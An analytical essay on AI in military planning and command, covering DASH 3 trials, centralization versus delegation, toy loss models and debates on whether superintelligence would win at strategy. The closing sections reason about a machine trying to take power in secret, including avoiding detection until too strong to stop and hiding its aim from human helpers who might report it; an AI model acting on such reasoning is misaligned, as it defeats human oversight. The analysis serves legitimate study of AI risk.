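None of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund. Maven Smart System, the most established American system, does a narrower job. It finds likely targets in images and other data and helps staff through the steps that follow. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that processing satellite images for a strike recommendation once took twelve hours and now takes less than a minute.

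AI has since spread well beyond specialist staffs. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon's research chief said that fewer than 50,000 of its three million people used AI at work. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the department's GenAI.mil service had reached 1.5 million users within six months. Most of them presumably use it to write letters and summarize documents, not to plan battles, but it will be easier to introduce planning tools to people who already use a language model every day.

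Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, credited machine-learning software that his command used with saving many aircraft in an American combat operation in 2026, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. He is well placed to know, but his own command chose the tool, and nobody can rerun the operation without it. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported another experimental sprint in September. On 30 November a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform war games in the coming years, according to Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*.

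### Who gains from a cheap staff

Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, fears that the Pentagon's choice of AI models favours centralized command. The Pentagon relies heavily on closed models, which run in large data centres and whose inner workings units cannot inspect or change. A unit can use such a model only while its link to the data centre holds, and the data centre is itself a target. Units can also lose a supplier without enemy action, as when the government ordered federal agencies in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. He also writes that China is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts.

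He wants units to control their own models and to command AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) as they would command subordinates, by giving them a mission and an intent. He proposes trial units of ten people and many agents, which would spend a year on real missions. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force.

Nichols draws on a hobby in which dozens of agents on his home computers search for underpriced hardware, and he admits that this experience does not translate to combat. The jamming in Ukraine still supports his point about links. But relying on a distant model centralizes computing without necessarily centralizing command. A captain could consult a model a thousand miles away and still decide for himself, as he might with a weather forecast. A general with a video feed could still interfere even if the model ran on the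 captain's own computer.

A better reason to expect centralization is that software may remove a practical limit on interference by commanders. Moltke warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on more work than he can finish, and this has protected subordinates from their superiors. If software lets a headquarters handle six taskings in the time of one, the headquarters can interfere more and still keep up. According to Ohlund, the Air Force also wants software to prepare combined options for a general who can order them, because a battle manager has no authority to launch a cyber attack or use a space weapon. As the tools get better at finding plans that combine aircraft, satellites and cyber attacks, more decisions will need someone senior enough to approve all three. The armed forces could delegate that authority, but they would have to change their rules as well as their software.

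Opponents of centralization also argue that headquarters are easy to destroy. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", because drones find large headquarters and missiles then hit them. Software might weaken this argument by reducing the number of people a headquarters needs, which would make it easier to hide. But it would still have to transmit its orders, and the enemy can look for the signals.

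Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University, and Kwon, an Army major general, expect AI to help junior leaders instead. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes an imagined infantry company in 2028. Its commander uses live drone data and terrain models to pick the ground that protects his flank, and sends a platoon there. Algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy, and the platoon leaders adjust the suggestions and give quick orders. A soldier might also give a swarm of drones an objective, its purpose and any limits, and the software could respond with the chance of success given the unit's condition, much as the subordinate in Boyd's contract could object to a mission.

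Jensen and Kwon add that this only works if the soldier and the machine share enough points of reference. Prussian officers got theirs from years of map exercises and staff rides. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record its decision games as data, so that software can learn what an officer means by a phrase such as "secure the flank".

The company in the example is fictional, but DASH 3 gives the idea some support. A planning tool should most help people like the airman who knew nothing about electronic warfare. Junior leaders usually have no specialist to ask, as a headquarters does. If the result holds in the field, AI will narrow the gap between a brigade staff and a company commander. However, the participants worked in a Las Vegas office, and a captain under shellfire has less attention to spare for a screen.

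Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, extend the idea to robots. They think requiring human control over each machine assumes that the machines have little autonomy and that a person micromanages them. They want people to set the intent and risk limits, then let the machine act within them. They also think the growing volume of information is pushing armed forces towards decentralization. But when they asked whether a machine could meet the principles of mission command, such as trust and initiative, their answer for several was "yes and no".

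Matei and Reed focus more on what each level of command knows than on where decisions are made. They think detailed reports should go up and short guidance based on intent should come down, and they consider this asymmetry a strength. They cite research that more information improves people's decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. AI would first turn raw video and reports into organized data, which they call condensation, and then pick out what each commander needs, which they call distillation. In their opening scene, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut sees one alert about an armoured column three kilometres away and asks for a strike, while analysts at headquarters study everything else.

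Their proposal conflicts with the hope that a common picture would let captains co-ordinate by themselves. McChrystal, for example, sped up his raids by sharing information widely. Filtering works best when somebody knows beforehand which facts will matter, as the RAF did in 1940. The captain near Bakhmut gets a guess that the column may be part of an artillery position, but no raw video to check it against. If the guess is wrong, the software may have left out the detail that would have shown the error. Letting him call up the source when he doubts an alert would meet much of this objection.

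The framework also gives the most complete information to senior leaders, who have the most power to interfere. Matei and Reed warn that this could tempt those leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. They propose careful design as the remedy, but they present no trial in which generals had the fuller picture and still let captains make their own decisions.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that AI can push command toward centralization or delegation, so commanders should decide deliberately how much to centralize for each mission. NATO's researchers reached much the same conclusion about command without AI. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) favor delegation more strongly. They advise the American military to look for uses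 of AI that draw on mission command, mass, deception and resistance to cyber attack, though they call their assessment preliminary.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Nichols, like Jensen and Kwon, describes mission command as centralized planning with decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that even the Russian army decentralizes execution in that sense, and that the Prussian idea was to centralize only the intent. AI makes this difference matter more. Planning has stayed at headquarters partly because it needs a staff, which a captain doesn't have. If AI can give him a usable plan in under a minute, headquarters has less reason to write one for him and would lose little by sending only its intent. It would still have to plan whatever several units must do together.

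### Doubts about the machine planner

Claude's example of the weapon and the cloud is a weak basis for a lasting objection to AI planning, though critics often cite mistakes of this kind. Claude blamed the two weeks that developers had to build their tools, and he expected later versions to account for such things. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, or invented facts, in DASH 3, but Ohlund remained wary of models that had not learned military jargon.

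The same caution applies to Drinkall's own experiment. He ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found that all three sometimes chose civilian targets. Developers have since replaced these models, so his rates are weak evidence about current ones. His measures are still useful because a tactically valid course of action can be unlawful. He counts how often a model picks a civilian target and how many civilian deaths it accepts, and the published DASH results include neither.

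The argument that machines trained on the past will fail at anything new has also become harder to defend. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that such systems may narrow the range of interpretations a commander considers, but in DASH 3 people failed on unfamiliar problems more often than the best machine did. The remaining question concerns the twenty-page briefing. People chose what went into it, and most of what they chose could be measured. If it had described the enemy's leader wrongly, a tool that remembered every word would have built the error into every plan.

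Current models are also uneven in ways that are hard to predict. Nichols gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person thirty hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Later models may well manage the short task, but officers would still be unwise to assume a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. Nichols sensibly wants commanders to qualify agents separately for each kind of mission.

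As models improve, there is more reason to doubt whether people can check their plans well. Claude thinks people will have to check the options for the foreseeable future, and Frost expects teams of people and machines to outperform either alone. But the checkers would be officers like those in DASH 3, whose own plans were valid about half the time. They may do better at checking, which is easier than writing a plan, but they would have to do it quickly. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time and an officer reviews five or six plans an hour, he will see a bad one about every six hours. People who work with a reliable machine tend to stop looking for errors, a habit that researchers call automation bias. Matei and Reed cite a warning that it could leave the AI commanding the humans in practice. Distrust can be as wasteful. In tests several years ago, one American fighter pilot switched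 off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

A better model would not solve the problem of responsibility either. An army can retrain, dismiss or prosecute an officer who fails, but an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind for a court to find. Nichols concludes that the commander who fielded the agents bears full responsibility, even for orders that the agents passed to one another and no human wrote. A general in that position has the same reason to watch and intervene as the colonel with live video, but has far more activity to monitor.

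## Which reasons for delegating would bind a machine commander

A general who answers for many software agents has too much to watch. Suppose a single machine, far more capable than any staff, replaced him, planned the whole operation and directed its parts. Armies have given seven main reasons against such central control: reports arrive late, a commander can attend to only a few units, communications fail, soldiers know things that never reach headquarters, events are hard to predict, the enemy adapts, and close control damages subordinates' morale.

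A machine commander might think faster than a human one, see more through better sensors, or reason better about what it sees. These advantages would weaken different reasons for delegating.

| Reason to delegate | Faster thinking | Better sensors | Greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports | Removes the wait for a decision | Shorten the time to notice an event | Little effect |
| Limited attention | Largely removes it | Make it worse by adding reports | Helps to sort the reports |
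| Broken links | No effect | No effect | Better instructions for when links fail |
| Knowledge that stays at the front | No effect | Capture some of it | Infers some of it |
| Unpredictable events | Quicker corrections | A little more foresight | Helps up to a limit |
| An enemy who adapts | Quicker responses | Help a great deal, unless he can hide | Exploits his habits, if he has any |
| Subordinates' morale | No effect | May make it worse | Perhaps better explanations |

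### Late reports and limited attention

Before a unit can be ordered to respond to an event, somebody has to notice the event, report it, decide what to do and pass on the decision. Sensors shorten the first step, radio shortens the reporting, and a fast machine could decide almost instantly. The unit then needs time to move, but it would need just as long if its own captain gave the order, so slow vehicles are no reason to delegate.

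A toy example with invented numbers shows how delay affects the choice. Suppose an order loses 4 points of effectiveness for every hour that headquarters is behind events. A captain who decides on the spot loses 9 points because he cannot see what his neighbours are doing. If headquarters is three hours behind, its order loses 12 points, so the army should delegate. If headquarters is half an hour behind, its order loses only 2, so the army should centralize. The two methods lose the same amount when headquarters is two and a quarter hours behind. By Lossberg's figures from the First World War, a report and an order together took sixteen to twenty hours, which would mean a loss of 64 to 80 points.

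A shared map and good planning software can lower the captain's cost too. If they cut it from 9 to 1, he does better than the headquarters that is half an hour behind. Faster communications therefore favour the centre only if they help it more than they help the captain.

A machine would also remove most of the limit on a commander's attention. General McChrystal could not personally approve ten raids a night in Iraq, but a machine could run a separate copy of itself for each raid. The copies would still have to coordinate their decisions. A computer could check all 4,950 pairs among a hundred units for conflicts, which is too many for a staff.

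### Broken links

In the toy example, a headquarters running half an hour behind incurs a loss of 2 when its radios work. Now suppose the links fail 30 per cent of the time, and units that hear nothing keep following orders that are twelve hours old, for a loss of 48. The average loss under central control is then 70 per cent of 2 plus 30 per cent of 48, or 15.8, much worse than the 9 for leaving every decision to the captains. With these numbers, central control is the worse choice once links fail more than about 15 per cent of the time.

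If the captains may decide for themselves whenever they are cut off, the average falls to 70 per cent of 2 plus 30 per cent of 9, or 4.1, which is better than either pure method. A more intelligent headquarters can do little about the 48, because it cannot reach captains who are cut off, but it can give them this authority beforehand.

The figure of 4.1 assumes that captains who usually take orders can still decide well when they have to. If they are badly out of practice and their decisions cost 30, the average rises to 10.4. Once their decisions cost more than about 25, the army would do better to leave decisions to them all the time. This is one reason to treat the ability to switch between ways of commanding as a skill in its own right, as NATO's researchers did.

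A force of robots would not lose its skill through lack of practice, but it could depend even more than a human force on its communication links. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, visited Ukraine in 2024. In a talk that year, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, he said that most of the drones there were remotely piloted and so completely dependent on the link to their operators. A machine commander could avoid this by putting enough software on each drone for it to finish its task alone, but it would then have delegated the task to the drone.

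A central headquarters is vulnerable to attack, however good its decisions are. RAND calls the air operations centres that direct U.S. Air Force campaigns a "single point of failure", because each centre's staff and equipment typically sit together in one forward building. Breaking Defense reports that precision strikes in Ukraine have killed a series of Russian generals. A machine can keep copies of itself in many places, so that no missile could destroy them all. But copies that lose contact with one another may give different orders, so the machine would need a rule about which copy is in charge.

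### Knowledge that stays at the front

Better sensors could collect some of what a headquarters misses today. In McDermott's example, a company's leader has not slept for two days, which a wristband could detect fairly easily. A machine might even guess from the sound of radio traffic that two platoon leaders no longer trust each other. Measuring people has side effects, though, as the body count did in Vietnam.

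*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Matouschek, Alonso and Dessein, 2008) models a company whose managers have reasons to shade their reports. Each division must suit its decisions to local conditions while fitting in with the other divisions. Only the division's manager knows those conditions, and he cares more about his own division than about the rest. He can tell headquarters or the other managers whatever he likes, because nobody can check his reports and he faces no penalty for shading them.

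A greater need to coordinate makes a company's division managers more open with one another and less open with headquarters, according to research by Matouschek and colleagues summarized in Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008). Leaving decisions to the managers can therefore be better than centralizing them, even when coordination is extremely important.

As a rough example, suppose two battalions should attack at about the same time, but one commander would like to start at two in the morning and the other at six. Their brigade splits the difference and chooses four. If the first commander had claimed he needed to start at midnight, the brigade would have chosen three, which suits him better. The more the brigade cares about a single starting time, the less it will adjust to either commander's real needs, and the more each has to exaggerate to get what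 he wants. If the commanders settle the time between themselves, misleading the other is riskier, because both will suffer if they attack hours apart.

The model also gives a reason to centralize. Managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell one another, so headquarters can know more about local conditions than the managers do, although it observes nothing itself. Matouschek and colleagues also find that one division should decide for all of them when it has more private information than the others, the managers are not too biased, and coordination matters a great deal. The German army did something similar in the winter of 1916–17, when it put reinforcements under the battalion commander already at the front.

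All these results assume that managers have their own interests and information that headquarters cannot check. A machine commander with its own sensors could check many of its subordinates' claims. It could also direct other machines, which would have no reason to exaggerate unless someone had trained them to look good on some measure of their own. A machine commanding people would still face the problem, because no sensor shows how much risk a battalion commander is really willing to take.

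In the toy example, suppose that information that never leaves the front adds 8 to the loss from every central decision. The headquarters half an hour behind then has a total loss of 10, so the army should delegate even though the links are fast and reliable. Centralizing would be worthwhile only if a better machine cut that 8 to below 7. Whether it could probably depends on the task, since a captain can tell much more than a machine could from camera footage about whether his men will attack, but perhaps not about where the minefield is.

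### Events that nobody can predict

Some limits on foresight apply to any planner, human or machine. If errors in a picture of the front double every six hours, a planner who misplaces an enemy column by one kilometre will be wrong by two kilometres after six hours and by sixteen after a day. Sensors a thousand times better would cut the starting error to a metre, but it would grow back to about a kilometre in ten doublings, or 60 hours. Sensors a million times better would extend that to 120 hours. A more intelligent planner could get more out of the same starting picture, but could not do better than a perfect model of how the errors grow.

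Planning for every possibility has a similar limit. If each day can turn out in ten significantly different ways, a plan covering five days has 100,000 branches, and each additional day takes ten times as much computing power.

Real wars fit these models only loosely. Errors do not double at a steady rate, and many stay small. A staff can estimate fairly well how much fuel an army will burn in a week, even though nobody can predict which truck will break down. A large enough superiority, such as Konev had in January 1945, makes many errors harmless. Other errors grow suddenly, as when a defender blows up a bridge a minute before the attackers reach it.

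Commanders also reassess the situation and correct errors as they go. If errors double every six hours and headquarters updates its picture every two, the errors grow by only about a quarter between updates. Fighter Command's controllers guided squadrons this way, changing the course they gave as the raid moved. A commander who can correct his course quickly has less need for the accurate predictions that Mattis thought impossible.

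Unpredictable events are thus a good reason for any commander to avoid long, detailed plans. They are a reason to delegate only if the people on the spot can correct course sooner or better than headquarters can. Moltke's generals could, because he might hear nothing for hours. A machine that saw each event as soon as its subordinates did could leave its plan as open as Moltke's and still make the later decisions itself.

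### An enemy who adapts

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment. The planner wins if both coins show the same side, and the opponent wins if they differ. If the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the planner wins half the time whatever he does. Greater intelligence would not help him, because the opponent's choice does not depend on any reasoning he could work out.

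The protection weakens as the opponent's choices become more predictable. An opponent who shows heads 60 per cent of the time will lose 60 per cent of the games to a planner who notices. Many people who try to be unpredictable probably fall into patterns, such as avoiding the same choice three times in a row, and a machine could find patterns too faint for a person to see.

The game also assumes that neither player can see the other's coin early. If the planner has a sensor that reads the opponent's coin correctly 80 per cent of the time before he shows his own, he wins 80 per cent of the games, even when the opponent's toss is perfectly random. Randomizing protects a defender against prediction but not against observation, and a war leaves more time for observation than a coin game because divisions take days to move. Concealment therefore matters more than unpredictability to an army facing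 a very intelligent enemy. Burdette and colleagues at RAND treat hiding against finding as one of four competitions that AI could change, separately from centralized against decentralized command, but the competition over command may depend a good deal on the one between hiding and finding.

War also differs from matching pennies because some choices are worth more than others and one side may be stronger. Suppose an attacker gains 2 by landing on a good beach, 1 by landing on a poor one, and nothing if the beach is defended. The defender has enough troops to guard only one. The defender's best policy is to guard the good beach at random two-thirds of the time, which holds the attacker's average gain to two-thirds wherever he lands. If the attacker has enough troops to land on both beaches, he gains at least 1 every time without having to outguess the defender.

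*The enemy gets the last hit*, a short post on the forum LessWrong by a self-confessed bad chess player, advises beginners never to end a calculation on their own move, but to continue until they have allowed for the opponent's reply. The same principle applies in computer security, where the team playing the attacker should have the last move. Halutz's 2006 plan for Lebanon in effect made no allowance for the enemy's reply. Blue's planners in Millennium Challenge did allow for a reply when they planned to bomb Red's communications, but they expected the wrong one.

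A more capable planner would look further ahead and consider more responses. This would give it a large advantage over an enemy who tried to pick the best move, but none over one who chose by a secret coin toss. Armies can rarely choose at random, though. A general who placed his only reserve that way would often have it in the wrong place, and would struggle to justify the decision to his government.

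### Morale

The Prussian order of 1858 objected to interference by superiors mainly because it harmed morale and training, and better information would not prevent that harm. An intelligent machine could interfere more often than any general and give better reasons for doing so, but its subordinates might still resent the interference.

This reason disappears if the subordinates are machines, because drones have no pride to injure. There is hardly any evidence of how human soldiers would respond to a machine commander, since no army has yet put one in charge of large numbers of people. Russian assault troops do follow a drone operator's instructions across open ground, so close control does not always stop men from fighting, but these troops have little choice. Soldiers may also be less willing to die on the orders of a commander who risks nothing, though generals have long sent men to their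 deaths from distant headquarters.

A machine would also need the co-operation of people it could not command, such as allies and civilians. One commenter on LessWrong thought that people advised by AI would have an advantage over an AI acting alone, because others would see them as less dangerous and trust them more. If so, a machine might do better to work through human officers and leave them some decisions, even ones it could make better itself.

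### Whether strategy rewards intelligence

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the best-known argument that a very intelligent machine would gain less from planning far ahead than people expect. They accept that someone may build a system far better than people in many fields, and that it may even have long-term goals. But they think its rivals would be people with AI tools of their own, which would reduce its advantage.

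They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, such as a program that passes its tests or a design for a bridge. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until the company has tried it. They expect AI to be very useful for short-term goals. Over longer periods, prediction errors grow until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, and extra intelligence no longer helps.

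Weather forecasting is their main example. Complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin for the next few days, but the margin shrinks for forecasts further ahead. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He advises forecasters not to waste effort on "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, or on "cloud-like" ones, which even elaborate statistical models can't answer.

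Barak and Edelman then imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could check whether the share grew. The AI chief executive would have to offer strategies beyond such advice, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that takes thousands of branching moves to explain. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such elaborate strategies to succeed.

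They support this with scores from tests that the Swedish army gave men at entry. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and economists about 1, but chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85, although they earned about three times as much as doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top one in a thousand, about three standard deviations above the mean.

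The essay also appeared on LessWrong as *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, where one commenter replied that this does not follow. If a job needs several qualities, the people who get it will seldom have an extreme score on any one of them. Suppose boards pick the top one in a thousand people on the total of sixteen unrelated and equally important qualities, one of which is intelligence. The people they pick will average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. Each extra point of intelligence would still help as much as an extra point of any other quality.

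The Swedish scores also rise with company size, averaging about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean for chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees, 0.6 for those with 25 to 249, and 0.85 for those with more. This suggests that greater intelligence keeps helping, though larger companies may simply be able to attract cleverer people. In a reply on LessWrong, Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. The scores come only from people, so they provide very little evidence about a mind outside the human range.

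Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected to the argument from chaos. The influence of a chaotic system's starting point fades only if the system stays within fixed bounds, but money and technology can accumulate for a very long time. A planner can therefore aim to have more factories in twenty years without forecasting any particular event along the way. Barak replied that a simple rule will capture the predictable part of the future, and the rest is noise. He has a point, since deciding to build more factories doesn't take genius. But an organization can follow a simple strategy well or badly, and much of the difference lies in engineering and other short-term work, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

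Another commenter objected more directly that a superintelligent machine with no advantage in long-range planning would instead make simple, short plans in fields where it was stronger, such as breaking into computer networks. Such a machine would act more like Guderian at the Meuse than a chess master, looking for the next gap and going through it.

Barak and Edelman answer that people would have strong tools for the same short-term work, including tools for defending networks. Their case therefore depends on people having tools about as capable as the machine they face. They suggested that engineers might extract safe, short-term parts from a system that had long-term goals, but Edelman later agreed that this was "more likely than not to be extremely hard". One commenter asked how long a human with an AI adviser would remain in charge. Automation bias raises the same doubt about officers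 who check a machine's plans.

The 2022 essay also notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, and that the reward becomes a weaker guide the longer the system has to wait for it. Developers have since used the method widely on language models, including for long tasks. The argument about unpredictability has lasted better than this point because it concerns the world rather than the state of the software.

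### Beating a rival

A commander has to do better than his opponent, who is also guessing, but he does not have to foresee the whole campaign. In the toy example, a centre with a cost of 4.1 is far from perfect, but it beats an enemy whose headquarters is three hours behind and has a cost of 12. Chaos limits both sides equally, so the arguments about it are little help in judging which will win.

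How much a small advantage helps depends on whether the loser gets another chance. Suppose a machine wins each contest 60 per cent of the time. If a war consists of five such contests and the side that wins most of them wins the war, the machine wins about 68 per cent of wars, and more if there are more contests. But if a single defeat ruins the plan, the machine has to win all five, which it will do only about 8 per cent of the time. An army that loses a battle can usually fight another. A system trying to take power in secret might not survive being found out once, so the second calculation may fit it better, at least until it has become too strong to stop.

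The machine would also be free to delegate. A capable commander would know the history as well as the critics of a single strategic intelligence do, yet much of their case assumes that it would run everything the way Hitler ran the defence of Poland in 1945. In the toy example, the most efficient method was to decide centrally when the links worked and leave decisions to the units when they did not. A machine could follow that rule more consistently than a general who has to answer for his subordinates' mistakes. It could also send each unit only the information it needed, as Matei and Reed propose.

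A machine commander that delegated to copies of itself would avoid some of the trouble the younger Moltke had in 1914, when his army commanders Kluck and Bülow did not share one understanding of the campaign. But the copies would also share any weakness, as the identical players in OpenAI's Dota system did.

Delegating to people would be especially difficult for a machine trying to take power, because subordinates can use their initiative only if they know what the operation is for. The Russian planners of 2022 gave up much of that initiative by keeping their purpose secret, and a machine with a secret aim would face the same choice. It could tell its human helpers the aim and risk that some of them would refuse or report it, or it could give them detailed orders without the reason and lose the benefit of their judgment when events went wrong. Even a very intelligent commander would have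 this problem with human helpers, though not with machines that already shared its aim.
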